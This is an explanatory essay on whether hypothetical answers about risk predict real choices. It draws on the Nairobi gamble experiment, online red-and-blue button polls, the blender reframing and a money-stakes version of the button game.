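# Do hypothetical polls about taking risks predict what people do? Evidence from experiments with real stakes

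## What it means for a hypothetical answer to predict behaviour

A hypothetical choice is an answer to "what would you do?" that has no consequence for the person answering. Pollsters, psychologists, economists and philosophers collect such answers because the real situation is often too expensive or dangerous to stage. They ask people whether they would take a gamble, refuse an unfair share of some money, or risk their lives for strangers. Economists were already arguing over the practice in 1942, when W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman published a critique of it. According to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, the critique helped persuade leading experimenters to attach real payments to choices.

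The simplest check is to ask one group a question as a poll and give another group the same choice for real. *How Real is Hypothetical?* (Gneezy, Halevy and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test with students in Nairobi. Option A paid 10,000 Kenyan shillings for certain, which was about 80 US dollars and a month's income for the median participant. Option B offered an 89% chance of 10,000 shillings, a 10% chance of 50,000, and a 1% chance of nothing. One group of 159 students only imagined the money, and 47.8% took the sure 10,000. Another 159 were paid according to their choice, and 56.0% took the sure amount.

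Whether the poll predicted the real choices depends on what it was used to predict. It correctly indicated that the students would split about evenly, but it got the majority wrong. The eight-point gap between hypothetical and real choices is small enough for chance to explain. In a second pair of options, neither of them certain (an 11% chance of 10,000 shillings or a 10% chance of 50,000), 17.0% picked the safer option when the choice was hypothetical and 31.8% when it was real, a difference that chance does not plausibly explain.

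A stated preference is what a person says they would choose, and a revealed preference is what their actual choices imply they prefer. Hypothetical bias is the difference between hypothetical answers and choices made with real consequences. The word "bias" doesn't imply that anyone lied, and the difference can go in either direction. In the Nairobi experiment, hypothetical answers understated students' caution when the stakes were a month's income. They overstated it when all the sums were divided by 100, with 27.5% of students choosing the sure amount hypothetically and only 14.8% choosing it for real money.

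In an incentivised experiment, participants' choices change what they receive. Everyone in the Nairobi experiment got a flat 400 shillings for taking part, including the students with imaginary gambles, but that fee didn't incentivise their choices because it didn't depend on them. Paying for every decision is expensive, so many experimenters use random payment: they tell participants, truthfully, that only some people will be paid, or that only one decision, drawn by lot, will count. They hope people will treat each decision as if it were the one that counts. But random payment can also change the choice people face, because a "certain" 10,000 shillings is no longer certain if it is paid only when that decision is drawn. For this reason, Gneezy and colleagues let each student in the paid groups make a single choice and paid all of them for it.

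### The share, the individuals and the change

In an invented example, a pollster asks ten people how willing they would be, from 0 to 10, to climb an icy roof to rescue a neighbour's cat, and counts 5 or more as a yes. A month later, each of them separately faces that situation in real life.

| Person | Willingness in the poll | Counted as | At the real roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | Yes | Climbs |
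| Ben | 9 | Yes | Climbs |
| Chloe | 9 | Yes | Climbs |
| Dev | 8 | Yes | Climbs |
| Eli | 7 | Yes | Stays down |
| Fay | 7 | Yes | Stays down |
| Gus | 6 | Yes | Stays down |
| Hana | 6 | Yes | Stays down |
| Ivo | 3 | No | Stays down |
| Jo | 2 | No | Stays down |

The poll predicted that 80% of people would climb, but 40% did, so it overestimated the share by a factor of two. However, the four who climbed were the four with the highest ratings, so anyone who used the poll to pick a rescue party would have picked well. The overestimate came from four other people who overrated their own nerve.

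A poll can also get the share right while being wrong about most individuals. Suppose that only Eli, Fay, Gus and Hana had said yes, but Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev had still been the ones who climbed. The poll would have predicted the share exactly, at 40%, but been wrong about eight of the ten people. Those errors wouldn't matter to an election pollster, because they cancel out in the total, but they would matter to a fire brigade choosing recruits, which needs to know who will climb.

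A poll can also be useful for what it shows about a change. If the roof is dry instead of icy, how many more people climb? Researchers call the answer a treatment effect, the change in behaviour caused by one deliberate change in the situation, and a poll may get it right while getting both totals wrong. Fitzgerald makes the point with a simple model. Let Y be the behaviour of interest, let D equal 1 when the researcher has made the change and 0 otherwise, and let S equal 1 when the stakes are imaginary and 0 when they are real. Then

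$$Y = \alpha + \beta_1 D + \beta_2 S + \beta_3 (D \times S) + \mu$$

where μ stands for everything else that differs between people. With real stakes the effect of the change is β₁. With imaginary stakes it is β₁ + β₃, so the error in the treatment effect is β₃ and nothing else. The usual test of hypothetical bias compares average answers under the two kinds of stakes, and what it picks up is β₂ plus β₃ times the share of people who faced the change. That sum can be zero when β₃ is large, and large when β₃ is zero.

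Fitzgerald gives the example of a sustainability label on a food product. In a version with made-up prices, shoppers spending real money pay 4 dollars without the label and 5 with it, but in a survey they say they would pay 3.50 and 5.50. If half of them see the label, the average is 4.50 both times, so the usual test finds no bias even though the survey doubles the label's effect. If they had said 6 and 7 dollars, the survey would have overstated both prices but measured the label's effect correctly.

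Two experiments illustrate part of this. Fitzgerald re-analysed one in which people chose whether to buy yogurt, some of them in a virtual-reality supermarket. Imaginary stakes raised the share who bought by 18 percentage points, but changed the estimated effect of virtual reality by less than a third as much, a change statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the other experiment, one person divided five euros with a stranger. Imaginary money made people more generous by over nine points. It also lowered the estimated effect of describing the task as giving rather than taking by over nine points, though this second estimate is very imprecise. Few experiments vary both the stakes and something else, so the argument here relies more on the algebra than on these examples.

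A related pattern appears in choice experiments, surveys in which people pick between options that differ in price and other features. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 57 articles that tested such surveys against more realistic choices. Many found that people overstated the total they would pay but not the rate at which they would trade one feature for another.

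The Nairobi experiment allows the same comparison for a change in stakes. When the sums rose a hundredfold, the share of students taking the sure amount went up by 20 points among those who imagined the money and by 41 points among those who received it. The hypothetical answers therefore predicted the direction of the change but only about half its size. In *Experimental methods*, a 2026 review of the rules that experimental economists follow, Gneezy suspects that real money is generally more likely to change the size of an effect than its direction. The Nairobi data can't show whether a person's hypothetical answer predicts that person's real choice, because different students made the imaginary and the real choices.

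### Why an unpaid answer might mislead

People lose nothing by getting an unpaid question wrong, so they may not bother to work out the right answer. In a 1993 experiment that Gneezy cites, Nathaniel Wilcox found that people spent longer over decisions for real money. But the Nairobi students spent a median of 136 seconds on the large gamble with imaginary money and 137 with real money. They took longer over bigger sums whether the money was real or imaginary. It is also unclear how much extra effort would change people's answers. Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 studies of payment in 1999, and the most common finding was no effect on average performance, although payment did tend to reduce the spread of answers. Fitzgerald counts only the 36 studies in that review that compared imaginary stakes with real ones, and in 26 of those the typical answer changed on at least one measure.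 Lack of effort probably explains much of the spread in unpaid answers, but it is a weaker explanation for averages that lean consistently one way.

Self-flattery better explains why hypothetical answers err in one direction. Olof Johansson-Stenman and Henrik Svedsäter compared hypothetical and real payments for a contribution to a wildlife campaign and for a voucher. Haghani and colleagues report that the hypothetical payments were significantly biased for the wildlife campaign but not for the voucher. Most people like to think of themselves as someone who helps animals, and a survey lets them say so without giving any money, whereas paying for a voucher doesn't affect anyone's self-image.

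People can also use a public answer to influence how others see them. In the red and blue button poll, someone who announces on social media that they would press the risky button to save strangers gets credit for courage without facing the danger. This doesn't always favour the kind answer, since some audiences admire hard-headedness. People can also answer to influence whoever will use the survey, for example by saying they would pay a lot for a park in the hope that the council builds it.

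Even people who think hard and answer honestly in private can be wrong about how they will act. They answer while calm, so they have to guess what they will do when they are frightened or when real money is at stake, without the feeling that will drive the choice. The Nairobi results are consistent with this explanation, since students misjudged their own caution in both directions, but the experiment didn't measure fear or temptation, so it can't confirm the explanation.

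### What a payment has to do

If unpaid answers are suspect, we need to know what sort of payment would fix the problem. The standard answer is induced value theory, which the economist Vernon Smith named in *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976). An experimenter hands out tokens and promises to buy each one back for 3 dollars. Participants don't care about the tokens themselves, but they like money, so the experimenter knows that each token is worth 3 dollars to them. More generally, if someone can redeem q units for R(q) dollars and has to buy them at a price p each, they keep R(q) − pq dollars. They do best to keep buying until the next unit would bring in only p, however strongly they like money.

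This works under conditions that Smith refined up to 1982. People must always want more of the reward. The reward must also be salient, meaning that it depends on what participants do in a way they understand, so a flat fee doesn't qualify. And it must be dominant, meaning large enough to outweigh other influences on their choices. *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory* (Smith, 1980) lists some of these influences: the effort of thinking and calculating, the fun of winning a game, and envy or goodwill towards the other participants. Experimenters usually keep each person's earnings private to limit envy and goodwill. Smith thought make-believe profits could be informative, but he expected the results to vary more with the experimenter, the group and the difficulty of the task. He also proposed a principle of "parallelism", that what holds in the laboratory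 holds outside it where conditions are similar, and wanted field studies to test it.

Smith built his theory of induced values for experimental markets, where researchers want to give participants known values. Researchers who study risk or generosity instead want to measure values people already have. If a payment dominates people's concern for strangers, an experiment can't measure whether that concern would lead them to take a risk for strangers. Gneezy similarly argues that induced values can misrepresent behaviour when the aim is to measure preferences.

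Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, sets a harsher standard. In *Skin in the Game* (2018) he argues that people's words deserve little trust unless they themselves suffer the harm when they turn out to be wrong. He cites the law of Hammurabi, under which a builder could be put to death if his house collapsed and killed its owner, and he would rather see a forecaster's portfolio than hear the forecast. A prize can satisfy Smith's conditions, but skin in the game requires exposure to loss. By that standard the Nairobi students had little skin in the game, even though the experiment was unusually generous, because they gambled with the researchers' money and would at worst leave with the 400-shilling fee.

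### The case for asking anyway

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made the best-known defence of hypothetical questions in the 1979 paper that introduced prospect theory, their account of how people choose between risky options. In a passage quoted by Gneezy and colleagues, they complain that results from laboratory gambling are hard to generalise because the bets are contrived, the stakes are small and the choices are repeated many times. Hypothetical choices let researchers ask about sums large enough to matter. Kahneman and Tversky say this method rests on the assumption that people often know what they would do if the choice were real and have no special reason to hide their preferences.

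Treating a hypothetical answer as a prediction assumes that people know what they would do and that they report it honestly. Either assumption can fail without the other. Honesty is much easier to assume for a choice between a 10% chance of one sum and an 11% chance of another, where neither answer makes anyone look noble, than for a question about dying to save strangers. Self-knowledge is most plausible for choices people have made before. But even for plain money gambles, Charles Holt and Susan Laury's 2002 experiment is evidence against it, because larger real prizes made people more cautious and larger imaginary ones hardly did.

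Paying participants can also cause problems. Gneezy describes an experiment in which people paid a small amount to answer IQ questions did worse than people paid nothing. David Danz and colleagues used a popular but complicated payment scheme to encourage participants to report probabilities truthfully. Explaining the scheme raised the rate of false reports to more than 40%, and participants were most truthful when the researchers didn't tell them the scheme's figures.

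Most payments are also tiny next to the stakes researchers care about. One recent test of the same kind of gamble offered at most 54 dollars and paid one decision in 42 to one participant in five, an average of 1.51 dollars each. In the Nairobi data, 56.0% of students took the sure 10,000 shillings when the money was real. A researcher who could not afford those stakes and ran the gamble for real at a hundredth of the size would have got an answer of 14.8%. The hypothetical poll, which paid nothing, gave 47.8%. The poll was also closer for the second pair of options, missing by 15 percentage points against 27 for the small real gamble. Gneezy and colleagues mainly wanted to measure the treatment effect, the drop in safe choices from the first pair to the second. The poll was closer on that too, but not by enough to rule out chance.

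A researcher with enough funding can check answers to a hypothetical question about money by offering people the same choice with real payments. No one can run that check for a question about risking one's life. The researcher can either ask a hypothetical question about death or pay people according to their choices about something milder, and in both cases has to argue that the answers predict what people would do if their lives were really at risk.

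## Online polls on risking one's life: the red and blue buttons

In April 2026 Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why, asked users of X to imagine that everyone in the world must privately press a red or blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. If fewer than half do, only the people who pressed red survive. According to Pirate Wires (2026), an online magazine, Urban later clarified that even toddlers have to vote, alone in a room and without help.

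| | More than half press blue | Fewer than half press blue |
|---|---|---|
| You press blue | You live, and so does everyone else | You die, along with everyone else who pressed blue |
| You press red | You live, and so does everyone else | You live, and everyone who pressed blue dies |

In experimental games, pressing blue would be called cooperating, which means protecting others at some risk to oneself, and pressing red would be called defecting, which means choosing the option that is safe for oneself. These terms don't imply that either choice is right, and many people think defecting is the right one.

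### Two kinds of equilibrium

As the table shows, red is never worse than blue for your own survival, and it is better whenever blue loses. Many people conclude that red is "the Nash equilibrium". Steven Conway, a lecturer in games at Swinburne University, calls it that in Open Forum's *Them or us?* (2026), as does a poster in the Straight Dope message board thread *Red button or blue button dilemma*.

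The game has more than one Nash equilibrium, meaning a combination of choices in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. Everyone pressing red is an equilibrium, because anyone who switched to blue alone would die. Any blue majority is also an equilibrium. If 70% press blue, for example, everyone lives, so nobody can do better by switching. A combination is not an equilibrium if some people press blue but too few for a majority, because each of them would have lived by pressing red.

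A better argument for red is that, in a blue majority, people who care only about their own survival lose nothing by switching to red and gain some protection in case others press the wrong button. Game theorists call an equilibrium "trembling-hand perfect" if it holds up when every player has a tiny chance of making that mistake. All-red is the only equilibrium that passes this test if people care only about themselves, but all-blue can pass too if they also care about strangers, because enough mistakes might leave your vote as the one that saves the other blue voters. One commenter on *ten variations on red pill blue pill*, a LessWrong forum post that collects rewordings of the puzzle, concluded that altruists have two equally good kinds of solution and that the difficulty is getting everyone to aim for the same one.

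### The case for each button

The best case for blue starts with the people who will press it regardless of the arguments, including some toddlers and some people who misread the rules. Everyone survives if just over half press blue, whereas red saves everyone only if all eight billion people press it, which won't happen. A commenter in *Friday Fun Thread for May 1, 2026* (2026), a thread on the discussion forum The Motte, described this as the difference between needing 100% cooperation and needing 50%.

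The number of people who need rescuing also grows as voters think about one another. In an earlier thread on the same forum, *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 14, 2023* (2023), a commenter who at first favoured red switched to blue after considering what relatives might do. The commenter's sister suspects her husband is colour-blind, so she might press blue in case he does so by accident. He might press blue because he knows she would, and the commenter's mother would certainly press blue to save her daughter.

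The case for red is that your vote will almost certainly affect only whether you live. Each extra blue vote also means one more death if blue still loses. Another commenter in the 2023 thread argued that the dangerous results are those where 10% to 50% of people press blue. At 49%, nearly four billion people would die. On this view, someone who cares about saving lives should want as few blue voters as possible unless a blue majority is likely.

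A short calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose N other people vote, where N is an even number, and B of them press blue. Your vote affects them only if they split exactly evenly, in which case pressing blue saves N/2 people. If fewer than half of them press blue, pressing blue kills you and saves nobody. If you value a stranger's life at ν times your own, blue is the better choice when

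$$\nu \cdot \frac{N}{2} \cdot P\left(B = \frac{N}{2}\right) > P\left(B < \frac{N}{2}\right)$$

An exact tie among eight billion people is extremely unlikely, but your blue vote would save four billion lives if it broke one, so the low probability and the large number of lives roughly cancel out. Suppose there are N voters, and q is the probability that blue's share lands within the single percentage point around 50%. About N/100 different vote totals fall in that range, so the chance of an exact tie is about 100q/N. Multiplying by the N/2 lives saved in a tie gives an average of 50q lives saved, however many people vote.

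Suppose you think blue's share is equally likely to be anything from 25% to 75%. Then q is 2%, and pressing blue saves one life on average but gives you a 50% chance of dying. Someone who values strangers' lives as highly as their own should press blue, and someone who values them less than half as much should press red. Now suppose you are almost sure that red will win and put q at 1 in 5,000. Pressing blue then saves a hundredth of a life on average and almost certainly kills you.

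So it isn't enough for defenders of red to point out that one vote among billions is negligible. The right choice depends partly on how many other people would really press blue, and that is a factual question. (The calculation treats votes as independent. Some supporters of blue argue that people like them will reason as they do, so that each of them is in effect choosing for a large group. The critic of blue in the 2023 thread replied that the same reasoning would make them responsible for the deaths of that whole group if blue got 49%.)

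### What the polls found

Know Your Meme's *Red Button or Blue Button Question*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of memes, traces the puzzle to a Reddit poll in April 2023. That August the X user lisatomic5 posted a version with pills instead of buttons and credited it to their 12-year-old. The pill version put only the people who answered the poll at risk, whereas Urban's version includes everyone in the world. The polling company YouGov asked Americans Urban's question in May 2026 and published the results in *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026).

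| Poll | Answers | Risky option | Safe option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, April 2023 | About 3,700 | 70% (blue) | 30% (red) | Not counted |
| X, pill version, August 2023 | 68,774 | 64.9% (blue) | 35.1% (red) | Not offered |
| X, Tim Urban, April 2026 | Over 95,500 | 57.9% (blue) | 42.1% (red) | Not offered |
| YouGov, May 2026 | 562 | 64% (blue) | 19% (red) | 17% |
| YouGov with other colours, May 2026 | 550 | 62% (yellow) | 24% (purple) | 14% |

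The YouGov figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because YouGov let people answer "not sure". Excluding those answers, blue's share is 64 out of 83, or about 77%, and yellow's is 62 out of 86, or about 72%. Both are well above the 58% in Urban's poll.

YouGov tested whether party colours explained blue's popularity. In US politics, blue stands for the Democrats and red for the Republicans. One commenter in the 2023 thread had bet that this association produced 99% of the result, and asked for someone to try the question with the colours reversed. YouGov instead randomly chose half of its 1,112 respondents to see yellow in place of blue and purple in place of red, and kept the rest of the wording the same. A majority still chose yellow, so party colours did not produce the blue majority. The five-point difference between 77% and 72% could easily be chance, though with samples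 this small the colours could also have an effect of ten points.

The results by party are harder to interpret. Among Republicans, 49% chose blue and 63% chose yellow, while Democrats barely differed, at 75% and 73%. Some Republicans may have been avoiding the other party's colour, but most of the change came from fewer of them being unsure, down from 18% to 8%. The share choosing the safe button only fell from 32% to 29%. Independents moved 14 points in the opposite direction, from 66% for blue to 52% for yellow, which party colours don't explain. Each group had only 150 to 210 people, so these differences may be mostly noise.

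In the YouGov poll, 68% of women and 59% of men chose blue, but the gap for yellow was only two points, so any real difference between women and men is probably modest. Several forum commenters had guessed that women would be much more likely than men to choose blue.

### Who answers, and why

People who vote in a poll on X choose to do so, and they tend to follow the person who posted it or someone who shared it. Pirate Wires reports that the YouTuber MrBeast got nearly the same result as Urban from a different audience, which is somewhat reassuring. But in the same month that X users chose the blue pill by 65% to 35%, users of another website, rdrama.net, chose the red one by 90% to 10%, according to the opening post of *Culture War Roundup for the week of August 14, 2023*. Urban's poll drew more than 95,500 votes, so its random sampling error would be only about a third of a percentage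 point, but that precision means little if a different website can shift the result by 55 points.

YouGov's sample is much better. YouGov picked respondents to resemble the adult population and weighted their answers by characteristics such as age, education and past vote. But the respondents were all US citizens who had volunteered for a survey panel, while Urban's vote would include everyone in the world, including small children.

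Information about the running result may also have affected the answers on X. While his poll was open, Urban posted that blue was "hanging on by a thread". A commenter in *Friday Fun Thread for May 1, 2026* recalled a split of about 49 to 51 before that post and suspected that it had rallied people to blue. This is plausible but unproven, since the mix of voters could also have changed as the poll spread. Nobody in the imagined vote would see a running total, though they might remember the polls. Another commenter in that thread, considering a version in which blue needs 60% to win, said that having seen poll results had influenced their answer.

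Critics of blue usually suspect that people press it to look good. The opening post of the 2023 thread quotes an X user who wrote, "Cost-free signaling is a hell of a drug." Signalling to other people surely explains some of the blue votes, but it can't explain all of them. X doesn't reveal how anyone voted, so someone can argue for blue in public and press red in private. YouGov's respondents filled in a web questionnaire with no audience, and they favoured blue more than X users did. People can still flatter themselves with a private answer, and none of these polls rules that out.

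Some people also answer for fun. The 2023 post attributes much of the 10% for blue on rdrama.net to contrarians who always pick the most dramatic option. Such answers could distort a close result, but they are unlikely to account for 64% in a YouGov survey.

Blue would lose Urban's poll if about one in seven blue voters switched to red. In YouGov's red and blue version, more than a fifth of blue voters would have to switch, even if everyone who was unsure pressed red. If the unsure split the same way as everyone else, more than a third would have to switch.

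### The same payoffs in a blender

In August 2023 Roko Mijic, one of the most active defenders of red, offered a different version of the puzzle, asking people whether they would step into a blender the size of a room. The blender kills anyone who steps in, unless at least half of all people do, in which case it jams and they all survive. People who stay out are always safe.

Stepping into the blender corresponds to choosing blue and staying out to choosing red, and the payoffs are the same as before except in an exact tie. Yet almost everyone finds it obvious that they should stay out. Mijic took this to show that choosing blue is foolish and that the original wording disguises this. Mijic also ran a poll on X and concluded that wording influences people more than the logic of the game does. One LessWrong commenter admitted that they felt drawn to the blue pill but also felt that nobody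 should step into the blender.

Rewording the choice can also push people toward blue. A commenter on *ten variations on red pill blue pill* described a mad scientist who makes every captive press a button marked "KILL" or one marked "PEACE". If at least half press "KILL", the scientist murders everyone who didn't. "KILL" is equivalent to the red button because pressing it guarantees your survival, but few people would feel comfortable defending it as common sense. Another commenter said this version was probably the best argument for blue they had seen.

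The commenters then argued about whether the wording should matter. One side held that two puzzles with the same payoffs have the same right answer, and that anyone who answers them differently is being misled by names. The other side replied, correctly for this kind of game, that your best choice depends on what other people do, and that the wording changes what they do. If hardly anyone will step into a blender, anyone who does will die, whereas if most people will press a button that they associate with saving everyone, pressing it carries little risk and might help. The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people who can't communicate coordinate by picking whichever option stands out, and here the wording determines which option that is.

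The blender version therefore shows that a poll on this puzzle measures the response to one particular description. It doesn't show that people who press blue are confused. A real vote would also need a description of the rules, and "you will die unless more than half of the world joins you" might lead to a very different result from "everyone survives if more than half press blue". YouGov's colour swap doesn't test this, because both versions of its poll described the outcomes in the same way.

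### Would people press blue if the threat were real?

In 2023, commenters on LessWrong disagreed about what people would choose if the threat were real. One predicted that over 90% would choose red if they had enough evidence to believe the threat. This commenter argued that choosing blue is close to suicide unless you can be fairly sure it will reach half, and that if blue is far ahead you might as well choose red. Another expected about 60% to choose blue and would have been surprised by less than 30%. The second commenter thought most people would see blue as the way to band together and would trust others to do the same, because that is how people respond to real crises.

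About 77% of YouGov's respondents who made a choice picked blue. For the prediction of 90% red to be right, almost nine in ten of those people would have to switch, a shift of about 67 percentage points. The largest gap between imagined and real choices in the Nairobi experiment was about 15 points, but those students were choosing between sums of money, which didn't require bravery.

A third LessWrong commenter, who was 95% sure that nearly everyone would choose red, cited British research comparing how many people say they would give blood with how many do. This is weaker evidence than it seems, since people who mean to give blood may be too busy or put off booking an appointment. Everyone in the button vote has to press something, and blue takes no more effort than red, so a switch could be explained by fear but not by procrastination.

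Fear could also spread through people's expectations of one another. Suppose someone would press blue only if the risk of dying were below 10%. In a poll, they can choose blue without thinking about the risk. In a real vote, they have to judge whether enough others will press blue, and if they doubt it, they press red. Anyone who expects this has more reason to press red too. A small loss of confidence could therefore turn a large blue majority into a small minority, while a population that stayed confident might hardly change its vote. This may be why thoughtful people predict blue shares as far apart as 10% and 60% from the same poll.

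Settling the dispute would require a representative group of people to vote once, in secret, without talking to each other, and while believing that they might die. If more than 90% pressed red, the first commenter would be right, and if about 60% pressed blue, the second would be. Such a vote would be too cruel to stage, even if the danger were fake.

Researchers can instead use a smaller loss, as long as it is real and people lose it only if they press blue and blue fails. They would need to repeat the vote with increasingly large losses, and ask the same people beforehand what they would do and how many others they expect to press blue. If blue's share kept falling as the losses grew, the first prediction would look more likely. If it held steady up to a loss of, say, a month's income, the second would look more likely, although losing a month's income is still far less serious than dying.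 Asking about expectations would help distinguish people who stop caring about others from people who stop trusting them to press blue.

Pressure may not push everyone in the same direction, either. *Patterns of cooperation during collective emergencies in the help-or-escape social dilemma* (2016) describes a game that imitates an emergency, in which players have little time to avoid a loss and can help others before escaping, with no reward for doing so. As the pressure rose, prosocial players tended to help more, while individualists tended to become more selfish. If a real button vote worked like this, some people would move from red to blue as others moved from blue to red, and the total might change less than the first commenter expected. But the game leaves out the problem of trust, because players could help someone without needing half the group to join them. Trials of the button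 game itself, in which people could lose money or their accounts on a small website, include this problem.

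## The button game played for money

In the summer of 2024, Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov, researchers at Birmingham and Cardiff universities, had people play the button game with real money. They modelled the experiment, reported in *Unrewarded Cooperation* (2025), on the pill poll of August 2023, but players who chose the risky option and lost gave up a pound, whereas in the poll's hypothetical scenario they would have died.

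The researchers recruited 98 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in online studies, and put them in 14 groups of seven. Each player saw a circle and a triangle and picked one. In the basic version, one shape was safe and paid £1 whatever anyone else did. The other was the cooperative choice, which paid £1 if at least four players in the group picked it and nothing if fewer did. The researchers switched the roles of the shapes between groups and found no preference for either shape, so the results don't depend on names like "blue" or "blender".

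The same seven people played ten rounds. After each round they saw how many players had picked each shape, but not who had picked what. The researchers paid players their winnings from all ten rounds. Players earned an average of £12.44, including a fixed £2, for about ten minutes' work.

Some groups played for different amounts. In one version, cooperators who failed still got 50p. In another, the prize was £2 instead of £1.

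| | Basic version | 50p for failing | £2 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe choice, or successful cooperation, pays | £1 | £1 | £2 |
| Failed cooperation pays | £0 | £0.50 | £0 |
| Players | 42 | 42 | 14 |
| Cooperated in the first round | 71% | 64% | 71% |
| Cooperated over all ten rounds | 70% | 59% | 44% |

The first round is the most like a poll because players had not yet seen what the others would do. In the basic version, 71% cooperated, similar to the 65% who chose the blue pill online. With only 42 players, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 83%, but that is still well above the 10% or less that one LessWrong commenter expected in a real vote. However, that commenter was predicting what people would do when they might die, while these players could lose a pound. None of the players answered the poll question beforehand, so the experiment tests only whether the poll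 got the overall share right.

In the first round, 67 of the 98 players cooperated, compared with the half or so expected if they had clicked at random. It isn't obvious why. A player who always picks the safe shape already earns the maximum, so selfish players had no reason to cooperate early to get others to cooperate later, as they do in many repeated games. Cooperation doesn't make the group richer either, since everyone also gets £1 if all seven play safe. A cooperator can help only other cooperators, just as only those who press blue need saving in the button puzzle.

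Konovalov and colleagues also doubt that players were simply too optimistic about one another, because cooperation continued after players had seen the results of earlier rounds. This argument is weak for the basic version, where a majority cooperated in 90% of rounds. Players who expected to succeed were usually right, so they had little reason to change their minds. But optimism can't be the whole explanation, because even a player who is certain that the others will cooperate earns nothing extra by joining them.

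### How little concern for strangers it takes

Suppose you think each of the other six players will cooperate with probability 0.7, independently of the rest. That is about the share who did cooperate in the basic version. The probability that exactly Q of them cooperate is

$$P_Q = \binom{6}{Q}\, 0.7^{Q}\, 0.3^{6-Q}$$

If two or fewer of the others cooperate, your cooperation fails and you lose £1. The probability of this is P₀ + P₁ + P₂ = 0.001 + 0.010 + 0.060, or about 0.07. If exactly three of them cooperate, which has a probability of about 0.185, you become the fourth and save each of them from losing £1. In the remaining 74% of cases, at least four of the others cooperate and your choice makes no difference to anyone.

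So cooperating costs you 7p on average and brings the other players 56p (three pounds times 0.185). If λ is the value you put on a stranger's pound compared with your own, cooperating is worthwhile when

$$\lambda \times 3 \times 0.185 > 0.070$$

which means when λ is more than about 0.13. In other words, anyone who would give up 13p so that a stranger could have a pound should cooperate. If 70% of people have at least that much concern for strangers, and expect one another to have it, the result of the basic version needs no further explanation.

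This is the simplest case of a model that the economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin published in 2002. In the version for several players, a person's satisfaction with an outcome is

$$V_i = (1-\lambda)\,\pi_i + \lambda\left[\delta \min_j \pi_j + (1-\delta)\sum_j \pi_j\right]$$

Here πᵢ is the person's own money, and λ runs from 0 for someone who is purely selfish to 1 for someone who gives their own money no special weight. δ is the share of a person's concern for others that goes to whoever ends up worst off, with the rest going to the total everyone receives. The calculation above sets δ to 0, so only the total matters. If δ is 1, only the worst-off player matters, and the λ needed for cooperation rises to about 0.28 because rescuing three people then counts for no more than rescuing one.

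Expectations matter much more than the choice of δ. With δ at 0, the requirement changes as follows:

| Chance that each other player cooperates | Chance you lose £1 by cooperating | Chance you rescue three others | Value of a stranger's pound at which cooperating pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 74% | 19% | £1.34 |
| 50% | 34% | 31% | 37p |
| 70% | 7% | 19% | 13p |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1.5% | 3p |

To cooperate, someone who expects only 30% of players to do the same would have to care more about strangers than about themselves, while someone who expects 90% needs hardly any concern for strangers. A cooperator could therefore be a generous person with ordinary expectations or a fairly selfish person with high ones. Konovalov and colleagues don't report what players expected of each other, so their results don't show which.

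As far as the odds go, a game with seven players is a reasonable model of a vote by eight billion people. One person's vote is much less likely to break a tie in the larger vote, but it would save many more lives if it did, and these two effects roughly cancel out. Suppose someone expects 70% of the world to press blue, and their uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Pressing blue gives that person a 2.3% chance of dying and saves 0.27 lives on average, so it is worthwhile if they value a stranger's life at least 0.08 times as much as their own. If they expected 40% to press blue, that threshold would be 0.70. In the seven-player game, the corresponding thresholds are 0.13 and 0.66.

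Applying the model to lives instead of pounds is harder to justify. In the model, a player who cooperates at a 7% risk of losing £1 should also accept a 7% risk of dying for the same chance of saving three strangers. Many people would happily give up 13p to get someone else a pound, but they may not value a stranger's life at 13% of their own, or act on that value when they face a 7% chance of being killed. The experiment shows that a modest amount of goodwill is enough to produce a blue majority, provided people's goodwill doesn't shrink relative to their self-interest as the stakes rise.

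### What happened when the prize doubled

The versions with different payments offer a small test of that condition. In the standard Charness-Rabin model, the amount of money at stake doesn't affect the choice, because raising it increases your own possible loss and the other players' losses in the same proportion. If players had the same expectations of one another, cooperation should therefore have been equally common in all three versions. Instead it fell from 70% to 44% over the ten rounds when the prize was £2.

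This is weak support for the sceptics, who expect people to abandon blue when they have more to lose, because only 14 people played for £2, in two groups. Konovalov and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but the size of their margins of error suggests that they treated the 14 players as independent, even though each saw after every round what the rest of the group had done. If cooperation breaks down in one group for any reason, all seven of its members may start playing safe.

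Konovalov and colleagues write that 90% of groups in the basic version cooperated in all ten rounds, compared with 58% in the 50p version and 55% in the £2 version. But the basic version had six groups, and no number of groups out of six makes 90%. The figures do make sense as shares of rounds. Six groups playing ten rounds each gives 60 results, and 54 of 60 is 90%. Likewise, 35 of 60 is 58% in the 50p version, and 11 of 20 is 55% in the £2 version.

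Both £2 groups had a cooperative majority in the first round. If one kept its majority for all ten rounds and the other lost its majority after the first round and never regained it, the total would be exactly 11 successes out of 20. The paper doesn't give results for each group, so this is only one possibility, but one unlucky group could have produced the entire effect. The paper gives a probability of less than 1 in 1,000 that chance explains the differences between versions, after correcting for grouping. Such corrections are unreliable with so few groups, especially with only two.

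First-round choices are better evidence on the sceptics' prediction, because players made them independently. In that round, 30 of 42 players cooperated for £1 and 10 of 14 for £2, which is 71% both times. Sceptics who think that people lose their nerve when they see the stakes should have expected a difference straight away. But 14 choices are too few to rule one out, since the true rate for £2 could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 88%. Reliably detecting a fall from 70% to 55% would have required about 160 players in each version.

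A sceptic could reply that higher stakes make trust more fragile, so that groups start out cooperating but stop sooner after a disappointing round. This fits the timing of the fall, but fits less well with the paper's finding that players' earnings in one round didn't significantly affect their choice in the next. A decline in cooperation that depends on seeing earlier results also couldn't happen in the button puzzle, where everyone votes once.

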